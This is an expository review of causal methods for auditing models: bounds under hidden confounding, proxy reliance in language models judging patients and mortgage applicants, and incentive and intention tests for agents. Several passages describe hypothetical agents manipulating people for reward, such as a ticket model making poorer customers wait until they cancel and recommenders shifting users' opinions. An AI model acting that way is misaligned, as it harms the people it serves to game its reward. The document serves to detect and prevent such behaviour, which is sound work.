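This method only allows hidden links between features, so an auditor could use it when region affects postcode and device, but not when region affects wealth and device. Kilbertus and colleagues also sketch a version for path-specific effects, which corrects the features on forbidden paths and leaves permitted features, such as contract tier, unchanged.

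### Bounds on each path

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects when the protected attribute shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder. Home region is a hidden cause of both wealth, the protected attribute, and device, a mediator through which wealth affects priority.

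The bounds use a number Γ (gamma) to measure the strength of confounding, with 1 meaning no confounding. In its simplest form, Γ limits how far a hidden cause can change someone's odds of having the attribute. If half of all customers are wealthy, the overall odds of being wealthy are 1 to 1. A Γ of 2 then allows the odds in any home region to lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so between a third and two thirds of the customers from each region are wealthy.

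Suppose that 70 percent of wealthy customers and 30 percent of the others own an expensive phone. Without confounding, wealth raises the chance of owning one by 40 percentage points. With a Γ of 2, the effect could be anything from 10 to 55 points. At a Γ of 2.33, the range reaches zero because region could then explain the whole difference. This would happen if everyone from half of the regions bought an expensive phone, nobody from the other regions did, and 70 percent of people from the phone-buying regions were wealthy.

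Schröder and colleagues prove that their bounds are as narrow as the assumptions permit. When the outcome is the prediction of a model they can access, they put the prediction itself into the formula, so they only have to bound how the attribute affects the mediator.

They then trained neural networks to predict accurately while keeping the worst case within these bounds close to zero. In one simulation with a hidden cause of the attribute and the outcome, they compared three networks:

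| Training | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fairness constraint that ignores confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The constraint that ignored confounding removed most of the indirect effect, but its results for the direct effect varied by about 0.05 between runs. The comparison favours the third network because it was trained to shrink the same bounds that Schröder and colleagues used to score it. Auditors may find it more useful that the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough. In a test on US prison data, the unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the third network predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the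 true effects in those data, so this test can't show that the bounds were right.

Auditors who don't know Γ can raise it until the bounds include zero, as Schröder and colleagues suggest, and report that value. For any smaller Γ, the bounds still show the direction of the effect.

### Hidden causes of past decisions

People who make decisions often know things they don't record. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, to compare treatment rates across racial groups among patients who would have died without it. Doctors may have noticed signs of danger that they didn't record, which would affect both the prescription and the patient's chance of survival.

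Their solution was to estimate the risk of death without treatment from a period before the drug existed. This estimate can limit the possible treatment rates even when hidden causes are arbitrarily strong. For example, if 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treated 50, at most 10 of those treated would have survived without the drug, so doctors must have treated at least 40 of the 90.

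For Paxlovid, this gave no useful limits because deaths were rare and more patients received the drug than would have died without it. Byun and colleagues therefore assumed that unseen danger could change the chance of treatment by at most a certain ratio between otherwise similar patients. Black patients in danger had a lower treatment rate than white patients for any ratio up to 1.11, and a lower rate than Asian patients for any ratio up to 1.21. Having diabetes changed the predicted chance of treatment by a ratio of at most 1.09. A hidden cause as strong as diabetes therefore could not fully explain the difference between Black and white patients, but a slightly stronger one might, as might a few weaker causes acting together.

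The ticket company could apply this design to its downstream question. It could use records from before it introduced the model to learn which customers leave after an ordinary wait, provided that customers' readiness to leave has not changed since.

Other faults in the data need the same kind of analysis. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined wrongly measured outcomes, missing parts of the population, and other company policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. Each of the 14 standard fairness data sets they studied had at least one of these problems, and about 60 percent had all three. In one test on the Adult income data, if up to 5 percent of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population was missing, a model trained to have equal error rates across groups could have had the largest possible difference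 in those rates.

Fawkes and colleagues also found that removing a single arrow between two variables could make their bounds much narrower. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, so that everyone can see which assumption produces the result.

### Using stand-ins for a hidden recanting witness

Sometimes the missing variable is a recanting witness. Suppose that, for privacy, the company removes postcodes from the records it gives an auditor, and its salespeople still promote higher tiers in affluent areas. The auditor wants to measure the effect of wealth on priority through contract tier, excluding the salespeople's influence. The auditor can identify this effect if they know where customers live.

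*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* shows how two imperfect measurements can replace the witness. In the ticket case, these might be an estimate of how wealthy a customer's area is, based on their internet address, and the courier depot that delivers their parcels.

If the internet estimate goes straight into the regression, its errors weaken the link with the outcome. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each point of an area's true affluence. If the errors vary as much as affluence itself, the regression slope will be only 1. Comparing depots corrects this, because the errors average out among each depot's customers. If one depot's customers have estimates 0.5 points higher on average than another's, their outcomes will average 1 point higher, and dividing 1 by 0.5 gives the right slope of 2.

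The general method looks for a "bridge function" of the internet estimate whose average, among people who live in the same kind of area, equals the average outcome there. In this example it is twice the estimate. The method requires several assumptions:

- The depot has no link to contract tier or priority except through where the customer lives and how wealthy they are. This fails if one depot's late deliveries generate urgent tickets.
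- Once the area is fixed, the internet estimate has no link to wealth, tier or depot. This fails if wealthy customers hide their location more often.
- Both measurements capture enough detail about the area. If there are ten kinds of area, each measurement needs at least ten categories.
- No hidden cause links wealth to the area, the tier or the priority, so home region has to be on record. The method does allow a hidden common cause of the area and the priority.

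It also relies on the untestable independence between different versions of the same person that ordinary mediation analysis requires.

In simulations with 1,000 people, designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 92 to 93 percent of the time. Using the stand-ins as if they were the witness gave intervals that contained the true value only 21 to 34 percent of the time.

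The method is harder to apply to real data. The paper uses it to estimate how much a college-preparatory track raised American students' later wages through better test scores. The hidden witness is a set of traits such as self-discipline. The paper uses lateness, absence and homework as one stand-in for these traits, and suspensions, fights and arrests as the other. It estimates a gain of $3.18 an hour for students with the traits that the college track produces, but a loss of $3.47 an hour for students with the traits that the general track produces. These estimates are valid only if suspensions have no direct link to the choice of track or to test scores. That is doubtful, since schools may keep suspended students out of demanding courses, and suspended students miss lessons.

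Even if every assumption holds, the method recovers only the part of the effect that passes through tier without passing through the witness. In the linear ticket example, this is the 0.6 points that wealth adds by leading customers to choose higher tiers themselves. The method still can't separate the salespeople's influence from the model's direct use of postcode.

### What to report when the bounds include zero

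Suppose the auditor of the ticket model believes that ρ is positive but can't rule out values up to 0.7. The forbidden effect through device then lies between −0.09 and 0.40. The auditor can report this range, the value of 0.62 at which the effect disappears, and the reasons for not excluding that value. They can also report two findings that don't depend on ρ: the model gives 0.5 points for each point of device score, and its use of device puts customers 0.4 points ahead for each extra unit of wealth. They can't say how much of that advantage wealth itself causes.

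A range that includes zero can still be conclusive. If the company tolerates effects of up to 0.1, a range from −0.02 to 0.03 would be acceptable, provided the assumed limit on confounding is right.

An estimate of zero needs a sensitivity analysis as much as a large one does. If the observed slope of device on wealth had been 0 instead of 0.8, a ρ of −0.2 would be enough to hide a forbidden effect of 0.1. In the extreme case, hidden causes would only have to explain 4 percent of the variation in wealth, compared with the 39 percent needed to explain away the slope of 0.8. Similarly, Byun and colleagues point out that equal treatment rates across groups can hide inequity if the groups differ in unrecorded need.

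Even if wealth had no effect on device, the model could still be pursuing the forbidden goal. Suppose that ρ is 0.62, so that making customers richer would not change their phones. Device would still have a correlation of 0.62 with wealth, because home region affects both. A model that aims to favour the wealthy can use that correlation regardless of what causes it. Testing whether the model switches proxies can still reveal this, because the auditor creates the test records and needs no assumptions about where customers grew up.

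## Testing agents that act over many steps

Editing a model's input records is not enough to test it when its decisions change the world in ways that affect its reward. In the downstream version of the ticket case, the model's reward is the average survey score, which it can raise by making unhappy customers wait until they cancel and drop out of the surveys. The auditor wants to know whether the model makes these customers wait because waiting will lead them to leave.

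Suppose the company has ten customers. Eight are content and always give a score of 9. The other two are on cheap plans and give a 4 after a quick answer. After a long wait they cancel, though they would give a 2 if they stayed. The table shows the average score for each action, first with the two customers behaving as described, and then assuming that they stay, or that they leave, whichever action is taken.

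| Action | Real average | Average if both stay | Average if both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quickly | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Make them wait | 9.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 |

### When an agent gains by controlling a variable

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X affects the reward that its best policies earn. For every optimal policy, there must be some alternative decision d for which:

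E[U with X as under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

U is the reward, and everything except X and its consequences stays as it is under the agent's actual decision. This is another nested counterfactual. The difference between the two sides is the decision's effect on the reward through X. In the ticket case, the optimal decision is to make the two customers wait, which earns 9.0. If they still waited but stayed, as they would have after a quick answer, the average would be 7.6. The model therefore has a control incentive on their departure.

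An auditor can often rule out a control incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal graph allows a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Such a path shows that the incentive is possible, but not whether it exists or how strong it is.

They use this criterion to redesign the recommender that might make users' opinions more extreme. The new version would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks, so it would gain no reward by changing those opinions. The prediction must not include the effects of posts the user has already read, so they suggest training the separate model on posts offered individually.

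Control incentives do not cover side effects. Suppose the company instead rewards the model for each ticket it closes that day, regardless of who cancels later. The model leaves complicated tickets until last, and poorer customers have more of these because their phones are older. Those customers may still cancel, although the model gains nothing when they do. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an "impact incentive" that covers both cases. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where a baseline policy would leave it. This is possible only if the variable and the reward both come after the decision, but they need not be on the same path.

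The incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at other steps. In Carey's example, an agent sets the digits of a lock one at a time, and the combination is 9-9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the second digit then makes no difference. A partly trained agent may therefore lack an incentive that it would have after more training. An auditor can still rule out an incentive on a variable at one step, whatever the agent does at the others, by treating the other decisions as chance events and finding no path through that variable.

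The answer also depends on how the auditor draws the graph. Carey describes a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Although the program and any harm it does stay the same, the auditor can draw it as maximising either reward or its own estimate. It has a control incentive on the future state of its environment in the first graph, but its effect on that state is only a side effect in the second.

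### Removing the incentive during training

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train agents that have no incentive to control chosen variables. It calls part of an environment "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Its examples include people's political beliefs and the market price of an asset. Customers' decisions to leave a company could also be delicate. The company could penalise its model for every cancellation, but the model might then avoid telling people how to cancel, even when another company would suit them better.

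The path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate state had developed under a default action, while everything else responds to the action itself. If the default is a quick answer, both customers stay in the calculation. Waiting then scores 7.6 and a quick answer 8.0, so the model answers quickly. The designer has to choose the default carefully, because if it were a long wait, both customers would be gone in either calculation and the two actions would tie at 9.0.

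Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

- simulate a trusted default policy
- use a rule for how the state normally changes
- keep the state at its initial value

The estimate must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

The first test of the path-specific objective was a simple simulated task in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. The ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, or −1 after subtracting a penalty of 11 for the harm. The path-specific agent holds the person's position fixed when it scores its actions, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way, earning 1.

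In a second version, the path-specific agent had a 10 percent chance at each step of acting at random. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then took the short way because it was clear. It averaged 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. An auditor who only saw it walking past someone in the river could mistakenly think it was pursuing the forbidden goal. To tell, the auditor would need to know whether it pushes people when it isn't acting at random.

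The other experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more likely to return after clicking and more interested in the topics they saw. Farquhar and colleagues trained a population of recommenders, regularly replacing the worst with copies of the best. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the scores used to choose which recommenders to copy.

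Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating the delicate state reduced the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable change in loyalty. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Some drift remained, but even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. Accurate recommenders cause more because they show people the same topics more often. The simulation assumes that seeing a topic makes people like it more, so it tests the method only under that assumption and doesn't measure how much drift real recommenders cause.

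### Why experiments cannot measure the effect over several steps

Suppose the ticket model sorts one queue on Monday and another on Tuesday, and its choices on Monday affect the length of Tuesday's queue. That length affects Tuesday's survey scores directly, and the objective counts this effect. The length also affects who leaves, which the objective holds at its default. The length is a recanting witness because it would need one value on the first path and another on the second.

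By the criterion of Avin and colleagues, experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if such a variable exists. Farquhar and colleagues apply this result to their own objective and conclude that experiments can identify the objective only for effects within a single step. Their statement of the criterion contains a misplaced "no" that reverses its meaning, but their example fits the correct version.

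A simulator avoids the problem because it can replay the same random events under both actions. Outside a simulator, the trainer needs further assumptions. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues, who found assumptions under which long records of a user's behaviour reveal what the user would have clicked if their preferences had not changed.

Inaccurate estimates matter less for training than for auditing. As long as the estimated delicate state does not depend on the agent's action, the objective gives the agent no incentive to control that state, even if the estimate is wrong. But an auditor who uses the same wrong estimate to measure how much an existing agent gains through the delicate state will get a wrong answer.

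Carey also considers penalising an agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Experiments can measure this impact by showing how the variable is distributed under each policy. However, the penalty creates a control incentive, because the agent now gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. That may suit a company that knows exactly where it wants the variable to stay, but not one that wants the agent to leave the variable alone.

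### When another variable carries the same information

A path-specific objective can fail if a variable outside the delicate state works as a proxy for it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) makes this objection to an earlier version of the recommender redesign, proposed in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). Its example is a mobile game that sells weapons. An algorithm can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the defeat on the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases it would predict if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

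This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player how to use a sword, so only the player's opinion differs between the two matches. With the opinion held fixed, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to think more highly of maces and also learns how to use one. In the algorithm's data, every player who has learned about maces has also changed their opinion of them. The algorithm could learn either that opinion drives purchases or that knowledge does, since both explanations fit the data. If it learns the second, it uses knowledge as a proxy for opinion, so holding opinion fixed has no effect and it will keep matching players with opponents who carry maces.

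The ticket model could do the same if it learns to predict survey scores from which customers have left and how many tickets arrive from cheap plans. Fewer tickets arrive whenever customers leave, so the model could attribute the rise from 8.0 to 9.0 to the fall in tickets. If the trainer holds the departures fixed but lets the number of tickets fall, the predicted average for waiting is still 9.0 instead of 7.6.

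More data may not solve the problem. A few players might learn about maces without changing their opinion, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

In a comment on the post, one of the researchers who developed the concept of control incentives agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. The researchers had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. The reply was that the problem is more serious than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

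Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a question of stability. They call a delicate state stable if actions that do not aim at it are unlikely to harm it, like a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They accept that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise a user can still do so if the posts that user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising. An example like this can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that one is stable.

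This answers the part of the objection about side effects, but the mace example also depends on a mistake about causes. A simulator with the right equations would remove that mistake by correctly predicting what happens if knowledge changes and opinion does not. Outside a simulator, the mistake can remain because nobody has observed that combination. Adding knowledge to the delicate state would help, but another commenter points out that the agent gradually loses its ability to do its job as more variables are added.

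The objective can still remove some manipulation. The same commenter imagines a site that suggests five posts in a row. Users click on each cat post 50 percent of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40 percent of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. If users leave after ignoring a suggestion, five panda posts get an average of 2.0 clicks and five cat posts get 0.97. The objective scores the panda posts as if the user's opinion stayed fixed, which gives them only 0.66 clicks, so the recommender shows cats.

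### Testing what an agent intends

Incentives describe what an optimal agent would gain, but an auditor usually has to judge a particular agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention through the reasons for a choice. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have started the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

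In the ticket case, making the customers wait earns 9.0. If they were certain to leave anyway, a quick answer would also earn 9.0. By this definition, a model that made them wait to raise the survey average intended them to leave, even though their leaving was only a means to that end.

Carey adds a version that takes control away instead. Under this version, the model intended an outcome if its chosen action would do no better than the alternative once that action stopped producing the outcome. Waiting would earn 7.6 if the customers stayed, less than the 8.0 for a quick answer, so the model intended their departure in this sense too.

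The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. The definition picks out the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good, which leaves out side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

All of this depends on what the agent believes. For auditors who can't examine those beliefs, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test matches the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from an alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. The second condition matters for the ticket model because both actions earn 9.0 once the customers are certain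 to leave, so a model with no preference between them might keep making people wait.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it. This agent intended to get the coin, according to the behavioural test.

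Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it advised chewing the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The apple was a useful control, showing that not just any fruit would change the model's behaviour.

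A third test gave a less convincing result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, a sentence meant to hold an outcome fixed can also change what a language model knows or prioritises. The tests were individual conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

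### Measuring agency and goal-directedness

These tests rely on the system adapting to its circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when its actions begin to influence the world differently. It describes experiments that can, in principle and under some assumptions, show whether a system is an agent. To test the ticket model this way, the company could count a departed customer as a score of zero. Making the two customers wait would then lower the average to 7.2, and an agent that adapts to the new rule would answer them quickly.

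MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that this approach sorts systems only into agents and non-agents. It also requires someone to decide which variables describe the world and which describe the mechanisms behind it. They propose a continuous measure instead, based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single decision, they assume that an agent with utility U chooses action d with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d]), where β sets how consistently it picks the better option. The measure is:

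goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of E[log P(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

One test scores an agent by how much better a goal predicts its actions than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on that goal has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for two options. The score is zero for any goal that the agent cannot influence.

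The auditor has to choose which variables to consider, because any system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. If the auditor leaves out the variable the agent is aiming at, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the system has no goal.

### When two goals predict the same behaviour

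Suppose the ticket model makes the two customers wait 80 percent of the time. It then scores 0.19 both for the goal of raising the survey average and for the goal of driving poorer customers away, because the waits serve both goals and β can be adjusted to fit either.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's decisions affect its final goal only through certain intermediate variables, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the goal itself. So if waiting affected the average only through departures, this measure of goal-directedness could not show that the model cared more about the average than about departures.

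In one of their experiments, the wrong goal also scored higher than the real one. They trained agents to reach a target area in a grid with a cliff, and made the area between one and four squares long. As the area grew, the agents' scores for their real goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it. But when the algorithm could search for the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the real one.

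More tests of the same kind can't help. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two goals after an observation:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | goal 1) / P(behaviour | goal 2)

If both goals predict the same behaviour in every test, the likelihood ratio is always 1. An auditor who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is trying to drive customers away will still have those odds after ten thousand tests. Settings where the goals predict different choices are far more informative. If the agent follows its goal 80 percent of the time, each choice that fits the goal of driving customers away but not the other goal multiplies the odds by 4. Five independent choices like this would raise them to about 114 to 1.

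Researchers could not tell from the original CoinRun agent's training levels whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, because reaching one meant reaching the other. They found out by moving the coin. For the ticket model, the auditor should also consider a third explanation, that training left it with a habit of making certain customers wait, which it would continue whatever the result.

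| Setting | Raising the average | Driving customers away | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | wait | wait | wait |
| Departed customers count as zero | quick answer | wait | wait |
| Only rude replies make people leave | rude reply | rude reply | wait |

The last two rows together distinguish all three explanations, though no single row does. The third row is the downstream version of switching proxies. The old method of getting rid of customers no longer works, and the auditor checks whether the model finds another.

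The model can only respond to these changes if it can detect them. A language model might read about the new scoring rule in its instructions, but a simpler system would need retraining, and the test would then measure the training process as well as the original model. With a language model, the auditor should also announce a change that doesn't affect the scores, such as a new layout for the survey. If this announcement changes the model's behaviour just as much, its response to the new scoring rule is weak evidence about its goal.

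## Measuring proxy reliance in language models that judge people

If the ticket sorter is a language model, an auditor can still edit a customer's record and see whether the ranking changes. The result is harder to interpret, because a language model has no list of field weights to compare with the company's policy. Some reliance on a field may also be legitimate. For example, a billing fault in the iPhone app could make iPhone tickets urgent. The auditor therefore needs to know how much reliance on the field the evidence justifies.

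### Comparing reliance with the evidence

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao work this out for simulated hospital patients. Their audit has five steps:

1. *Build a population.* Each patient belongs to one of two hidden groups, which the prompt never mentions. Some fields, called task fields, determine the patient's risk. Others, the proxies, tend to have higher values in one group. The auditor decides how much the proxies add to risk, which can be nothing.
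2. *Ask for a choice.* The prompt describes two patients and asks which should have priority. In the main test it also lists eighty other patients with their risk scores, so that the model can learn which fields matter.
3. *Swap the proxies.* The auditor gives one patient the proxy values that this patient would have had in the other group, using the same chance terms. The task fields and the other patient stay the same.
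4. *Measure the change.* Reliance is the change in the probability that the model picks this patient, averaged over 99 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.
5. *Compare it with a reference.* A Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, learns from the same eighty patients and chooses between the same pairs. Its own change after the swap shows how much reliance the examples support.

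The audit measures a path-specific effect, which is the part of group's effect on the choice that passes through the proxies. Hidden common causes can't distort this estimate because Wu and Xiao wrote the equations that generate the patients.

The main test used eight task fields and four proxies. When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted by about 21 percentage points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 24, Qwen3.7-max by 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra by 29.

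Wu and Xiao then raised the predictive value of the proxies in steps, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. If a model adjusted as much as the regression did, a line plotting one against the other would have a slope of 1. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers varied from run to run, so Wu and Xiao measured it again with two responses to each prompt. This gave a slope of 0.28, from the following figures in percentage points:

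| Regression's reliance | GPT-5.6 Terra's reliance | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 4.0 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| 13.1 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| 23.2 | 28.0 | 4.8 |

The model's use of the proxies is entirely unjustified in the top row and only slightly excessive in the bottom row. An auditor who looked only at the middle column would miss this difference, because its four results are similar.

The hidden group exists only inside the simulation, so none of these models can have a goal of helping or harming it. They still produced an effect of more than 20 points through the group's proxies. A large effect through proxies therefore does not by itself show that a model is pursuing a goal.

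### How the display of a field changes reliance

The models may have treated larger numbers as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labeled them either in order, from level 1 to level 4, or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which identified the same bands but did not show their order. The proxies again predicted nothing.

| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary labels |
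|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

All four models relied more on the ordered labels than on arbitrary codes, although chance could explain the difference for DeepSeek. Qwen still shifted by 10 points with the arbitrary codes, so the display explains only part of its reliance. The ticket company could easily run the same check. If its records score each area's affluence from 1 to 5, it could replace the scores with arbitrary letter codes and see whether the model relies on them less.

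The names of the fields also affect reliance. When the prompt contained no examples, giving the proxies names such as "community health index" instead of biomarker names lowered reliance by 7 to 21 points. This might reflect caution about social information, but a high score on such an index also suggests a healthier area and so less need. The effect did not last when examples were added. Sonnet's reliance on the socially named fields rose from −1.0 points with no examples to 18.6 with eighty.

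An auditor therefore has to test the same fields, names and display that the real system uses. In one comparison, leaving the proxies out of the test prompt hid an effect of about 14 points. Auditors also can't infer reliance from accuracy. With two sets of examples, Sonnet had error rates of 27 and 26 percent, but its reliance was 10 points with one set and −8 with the other. The effect disappeared when the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, but a company that can write down such a rule may not need a language model to apply it. An audit also has to include close cases, because the proxies had no influence when most pairs differed so much in risk that the task fields determined the choice.

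### Swapping fields in real records

The effect almost disappeared when Wu and Xiao used real hospital records. They asked Sonnet which of two discharged diabetes patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's payer, such as a private insurer or a public programme, and the source of admission. They replaced these with values that a patient of the other race (Black or white) with similar clinical data might have had. Over 1,200 pairs, Sonnet's choices moved by 0.2 points on average (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9).

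These proxies are unordered categories, so the result fits the idea that models read too much into scales. But the swap also changed the payer indicator for only 42 of the 1,200 patients. Even if each of those changes had moved the choice by 40 points, the average would have moved by only 1.4 points.

A response of 40 points is realistic. In a separate test, Wu and Xiao changed the payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points, although the rule that set the test's risk scores supported a move of only 10.4. The group effect in the hospital data could therefore be close to zero even though the model relied heavily on the payer, because the swap rarely changed the payer.

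Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger effects in mortgage decisions. They took real applications that lenders in five US states had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave language models each application twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area replaced. The new values came from a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same in all 8,373 pairs.

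Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. An audit of decisions alone would have missed two other patterns, which appeared in the models' reasons for denial. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions, but when it denied both, it gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority neighbourhood. It gave an average of 3.47 reasons for New York's Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the matched white ones. Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

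Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1.

These figures may not carry over to the systems lenders use. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat formats the models were trained on. The prompts also lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. And a field that gives the minority share of an area indicates race much more directly than a postcode does.

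### Audits that change only a name

Other recent audits have found no bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a reversal found in an earlier study of charitable aid was general. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most requests concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients, and the person's name was the only signal of race and gender. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files.

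None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered three domains, four groups and three formats, was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study.

A result like this is informative only if the audit could have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. After they collected more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not rule out one that large for lending or triage.

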